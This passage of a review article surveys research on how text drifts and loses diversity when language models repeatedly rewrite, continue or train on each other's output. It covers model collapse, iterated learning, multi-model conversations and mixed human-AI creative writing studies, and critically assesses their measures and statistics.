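With JSON, the small model lost 20 percent of the facts when it first converted the brief, but less than 5 percentage points more over the next five generations. With free prose, it lost about 22 points over those same five generations. A fixed set of fields may therefore preserve more facts in longer chains, though after six generations exact prose still kept slightly more, a difference that was not statistically significant.

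Careful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the wrong name was still there at the end of 83 to 100 percent of them, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief revealed the right name, so no later model could have corrected it.

The study has one author and compares only two models, which differ in much more than size. Its briefs are lists of facts with little nuance to lose, and its chains run for six generations, far fewer than 100. But most of the facts in the library article disappeared early, so chain length alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. A capable model clearly told to keep everything can apparently do so for at least a few steps.

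In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues found that distortion in translation chains also depended on how similar the intermediate language was to the source language and how common it was in the model's training data. Adding more languages or models often made the distortion worse. Mixing models may therefore add variety to the wording, as in the rephrasing chains, but reduce accuracy.

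Chains that switch between text and images can converge too. In *Autonomous Language-Image Generation Loops Converge to Generic Visual Motifs* (2025), Hintze and colleagues had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture, in a loop. Very different initial descriptions led to about a dozen generic scenes, such as lighthouses in storms.

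## From chains to model collapse and shared culture

In a telephone game, the text changes but the model doesn't, so even after the text has become distorted, the model still writes normally when given a new one. Model collapse happens when developers train each new model on text that the previous one produced. With each new model, the output becomes less varied and lower in quality, whatever text the model is given.

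### Training on a predecessor's output

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They found that repeated training on model output removes the rare parts of the original data and pushes models toward the most likely outputs. Sampling explains much of this. If a phrase appears in one of every 10,000 sentences, a random sample of 10,000 sentences will miss it about 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase is unlikely to produce it, and if it doesn't, later models can't learn the phrase from its output.

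This loop discards the human text after the first generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can largely avoid collapse if they keep the original data and add each generation's output to it.

Researchers have since debated how much protection is enough. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that later work found strong collapse even when model output made up a small fraction of the data, while other work found that checking the output before training helps. Another paper identified eight definitions of model collapse, so some of the disagreement is probably about what the term covers. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of creative work by people and AI, still calls collapse a structural risk because model output increasingly ends up in training data.

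### A breakdown without training

Perez and colleagues saw something similar in Mistral 7B under *Continue*, without training a model. By generation 13 of one chain, the text had become an appeal to make xiangqi, or Chinese chess, accessible to people with disabilities, and it contained 12 hashtags. Generation 14 contained 283, including "#XiangqiAccessibleGamingCommunityGrowth". By generation 45, the text was a long list of hashtags about inclusive design, each followed by a short slogan.

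Perez and colleagues call this decline "reminiscent of" model collapse. They ran four other chains from the same initial text, and the text length rose and fell abruptly. After a fall, the length returned to roughly its earlier level, which they interpret as a sign of an attractor. But in the chain they print, the quality did not recover with the length. At generation 49 the text was much shorter but still consisted of hashtags and slogans.

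The instruction to continue the text probably explains much of the breakdown. If a text ends in hashtags, a model may well add more, and the next model then receives little else. The result resembles model collapse, but only the text degrades.

### Chains of learners

The theory of iterated learning links the two loops. It describes a chain in which each learner infers a rule or a language from the previous learner's examples and produces examples for the next. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that chains of ideal Bayesian learners converge on the learners' prior, meaning what they expected before seeing any examples.

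Each learner combines the prior probability of a hypothesis, p(h), with the examples d to get an updated probability, p(h | d). The learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities and uses it to produce new examples. Now suppose that, across many chains, the learners' hypotheses already follow the prior. The hypotheses of the next learners, h′, then have the probabilities

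Σ p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′)

where the sum runs over all possible sets of examples. The result is the prior again, so further steps leave the overall distribution unchanged. Under fairly general conditions, chains that start elsewhere approach the same distribution. An experiment with people found a similar pattern. Participants learned how one quantity depended on another, and within four generations their chains settled on rising straight lines, whatever relationship they had started with.

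Perez and colleagues defined an attractor as a fixed point instead of a prior for two reasons. They wanted to follow a property of the text, whereas iterated learning predicts how a learner's hypothesis changes. They also wanted to avoid assuming that language models have priors the way people do. That caution is sensible, because a model that rephrases a text doesn't obviously infer any hypothesis from it.

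However, a fitted line has only one fixed point, so it can't represent a prior with two peaks, like the positivity of the Llama texts. Under iterated learning, a single chain can also keep moving among hypotheses forever, visiting each in proportion to its prior probability, and a fixed point can't describe that movement.

### Testing the theory on model collapse

Guo and colleagues applied iterated learning to the training loop. They started with 50,000 passages of mostly human-written text and trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for 10 generations. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of the original model. Any decline therefore passed through the text, as in a telephone game, rather than building up in one model's parameters.

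Rare sentence constructions disappeared fastest. The rarest quarter kept 32 percent of its original diversity, compared with 88 percent for the most common quarter. Irregular verbs also became regular, so that "wrung" turned into "wringed", while the very common "went" survived much longer.

The most distinctive prediction was about compositionality, the tendency of sentences with similar meanings to have similar structures. For example, a sentence about Mary giving John a book would have the same structure as one about a teacher giving a student a prize. Guo and colleagues expected compositionality to rise at first, because regular patterns are easier to learn, and then to fall, because nothing rewarded the models for communicating clearly. In Llama 2, the compositionality score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Mistral's score also rose and then fell.

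The initial rise could mean that the first rounds of training removed noise from the human text. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the experiment with artificial, perfectly regular text. The score again rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

The filtering experiment is more convincing. When a larger model selected the best 70 percent of the passages in each generation, compositionality was still 0.48 at the end. Keeping a random 70 percent gave 0.33, about the same as no filtering. Both filters removed the same amount of text, so the benefit came from choosing better passages. Selection also reduced the loss of irregular verbs from 43 to 15 percent. But the larger model was outside the loop, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could prevent these losses by grading its own output.

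### When models talk to each other

Perez and colleagues also tested chains that alternated between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B instead of using one model. The attractor of a mixed chain was often, but not always, between the attractors of the two models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied how models influence each other in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Unlike a model in a telephone game, each participant could see the conversation so far.

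They first had each model debate a copy of itself and turned its replies into embeddings. The conversations started close together but moved toward regions characteristic of each model. Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score, the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the model's own replies. They treat scores above 1 as evidence of separate regions. However, the average squared distance between two sets equals

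spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres

so the score is above 1 whenever the other model's replies vary at all. Two models with identical sets of replies would score exactly 2, and four of the eight reported scores are below 2. The better evidence is that repeated debates ended in similar regions, and that the models still separated when neither side had a position to defend.

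Ko and Geiping then paired different models and measured how far each moved from its usual endpoint toward its partner's. A value of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means movement the whole way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. GPT-4.1 nano's average is less informative because the published table pairs it with only one model, GPT-4o mini, from the same company. Claude Haiku was paired with five models, and each moved further toward it than it moved toward them, although the difference was tiny for Qwen 3.5.

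One habit that spread was commenting on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku did this most in debates with its own copy, and its partners did it more when they debated Claude Haiku. The pattern for opinions was less simple, as some models softened their positions while Grok 4.1 kept its strong ones. The models also changed a lot in ways unrelated to their partners, so the outcome was not just an average of two styles.

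### Groups of models

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. They did this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The groups kept using new words, but the meaning of their messages, as measured by embeddings, soon stopped moving further from the start. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of meanings.

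Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse. Their main measure is the distance between later text and the first ten rounds. A plateau in that distance does not by itself mean that the range of ideas is shrinking, because a conversation could keep visiting new subjects that are all equally far from where it began. A separate measure of variety did fall, but only by 0.02, whereas the gap between people and models on the same kind of measure was 0.31. The evidence that models have a narrower range of ideas than people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their range shrinks as a conversation continues.

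The researchers tried 13 kinds of remedy, such as mixing models, adding random disturbances and removing memory. None reliably broadened the range of coherent ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave one model a vocabulary about 36 times as large, but the output's distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, probably because random strings of words all have similar embeddings. Training a model to be diverse made separate conversations differ more, but mainly because each repeated its own nonsense. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiment could easily have missed modest improvements.

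A single model that kept responding to its own text reached a similar plateau, so the effect does not require conversation between models. Kong and colleagues suggest that the two loops may reinforce each other, because text from a closed group of models could already lack variety before anyone trains a new model on it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on the conversations.

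### Adding people

People might break up these patterns, because they bring different experiences and remember different things. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, placed 879 people and GPT-4o on five-by-five grids. In each of 25 rounds, the participant at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Every grid began with the same story about a man called John, who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it.

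Shiiku and colleagues compared networks of people, networks of GPT-4o and networks that mixed the two. Other people rated the stories from 1 to 5 and gave GPT-4o's the highest ratings for creativity. These stories were the most varied at first, but they became more alike over time and often turned to space and dreams. The mixed network started with less variety and finished with the most. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while GPT-4o tended to replace them. The researchers argue that this combination balanced continuity and novelty.

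That explanation fits the stories, but the comparison is weak because it seems to rest on only one network of each kind. Each condition had 625 contributions, the number needed to fill one network of 25 positions for 25 rounds. More stories from the same network would not show whether another would develop the same way. The mixed network was also less than half human, since the reported totals imply 254 contributions from people and 371 from GPT-4o.

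*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used separate chains instead of a network. Each chain had six stages, in which participants planned a story, wrote it, and then twice reviewed and revised it. Some chains used only people and others only GPT-4 Turbo. In mixed chains, people did one kind of task and the model did the rest.

| Measure | People only | AI only | Mixed |
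|---|---|---|---|
| Network stories, creativity (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 3.57 | 2.33 |
| Network stories, diversity | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Six-stage chains, creativity (1 to 7) | 4.35 | 5.10 | 4.54 to 5.33 |
| Six-stage chains, diversity | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.21 to 0.40 |

In both studies, people rated the AI stories as more creative, but the studies reached different conclusions about diversity, at least partly because they measured it differently. Shiiku and colleagues compared the words of stories that all descended from one original, so people lowered their diversity score by keeping John and his cat from that original. Li and colleagues used embeddings to compare separate chains that answered the same prompt, each with its own plan. The model's tendencies made its stories alike across chains. In two of the model's chains, for example, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the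 loss of his daughter.

The diversity of the stories depended heavily on the stage at which people took part. When people only reviewed drafts, the final stories were about as uniform as those from the model alone. When they wrote the plan, diversity reached 0.36 and creativity stayed close to the level of the model alone. When they did the revisions, diversity rose to 0.40. Average creativity was then the lowest of the mixed conditions, but the differences in creativity among those conditions were not statistically significant.

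Later AI stages removed some of the diversity that people had introduced. Diversity fell over the two revisions by 0.04 after a human plan and by 0.08 after a human draft. It fell by 0.11 in chains with only people, so revision can make stories more alike without any AI. The study used one older model and four prompts, with about 24 chains per condition. A model with more varied output might leave less diversity for people to add.

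### Beyond the laboratory

All these findings come from experiments and simulations in which researchers decided who received which text. Youngblood and colleagues conclude that the field still needs to study many people and models interacting over many rounds. They describe experiments in which a machine's influence lasted. In one, AI agents introduced a strategy that only 1 in 600 people had discovered alone, and it persisted through four later generations of people. In another, a network amplified a slight bias in human judgements and passed it on to new participants, which did not happen in an equivalent chain of people.

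Evidence from published work is less direct. The review reports that more than half of new books in 2025 were written with AI help, and that plots recur far more often in stories by language models than in stories by people. Such comparisons can show that texts are uniform, but not that repeated rewriting made them so. To establish the cause, researchers would need to know which texts were rewritten from which, and published texts rarely record this. None of the studies in the review follows published text through successive rewritings by models.

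Its closest example is a study of Artbreeder, a website where users make new pictures by remixing existing ones. The study traced 130,882 lines of descent and found that they drifted toward a limited set of themes. Users tended to build on simple, familiar images, although remixes of unusual ones became more popular. The drift therefore reflected people's choices as well as what the image generator made easy to produce. In a telephone game no one chooses which version to pass on, so a chain of models cannot reproduce that part of the process.
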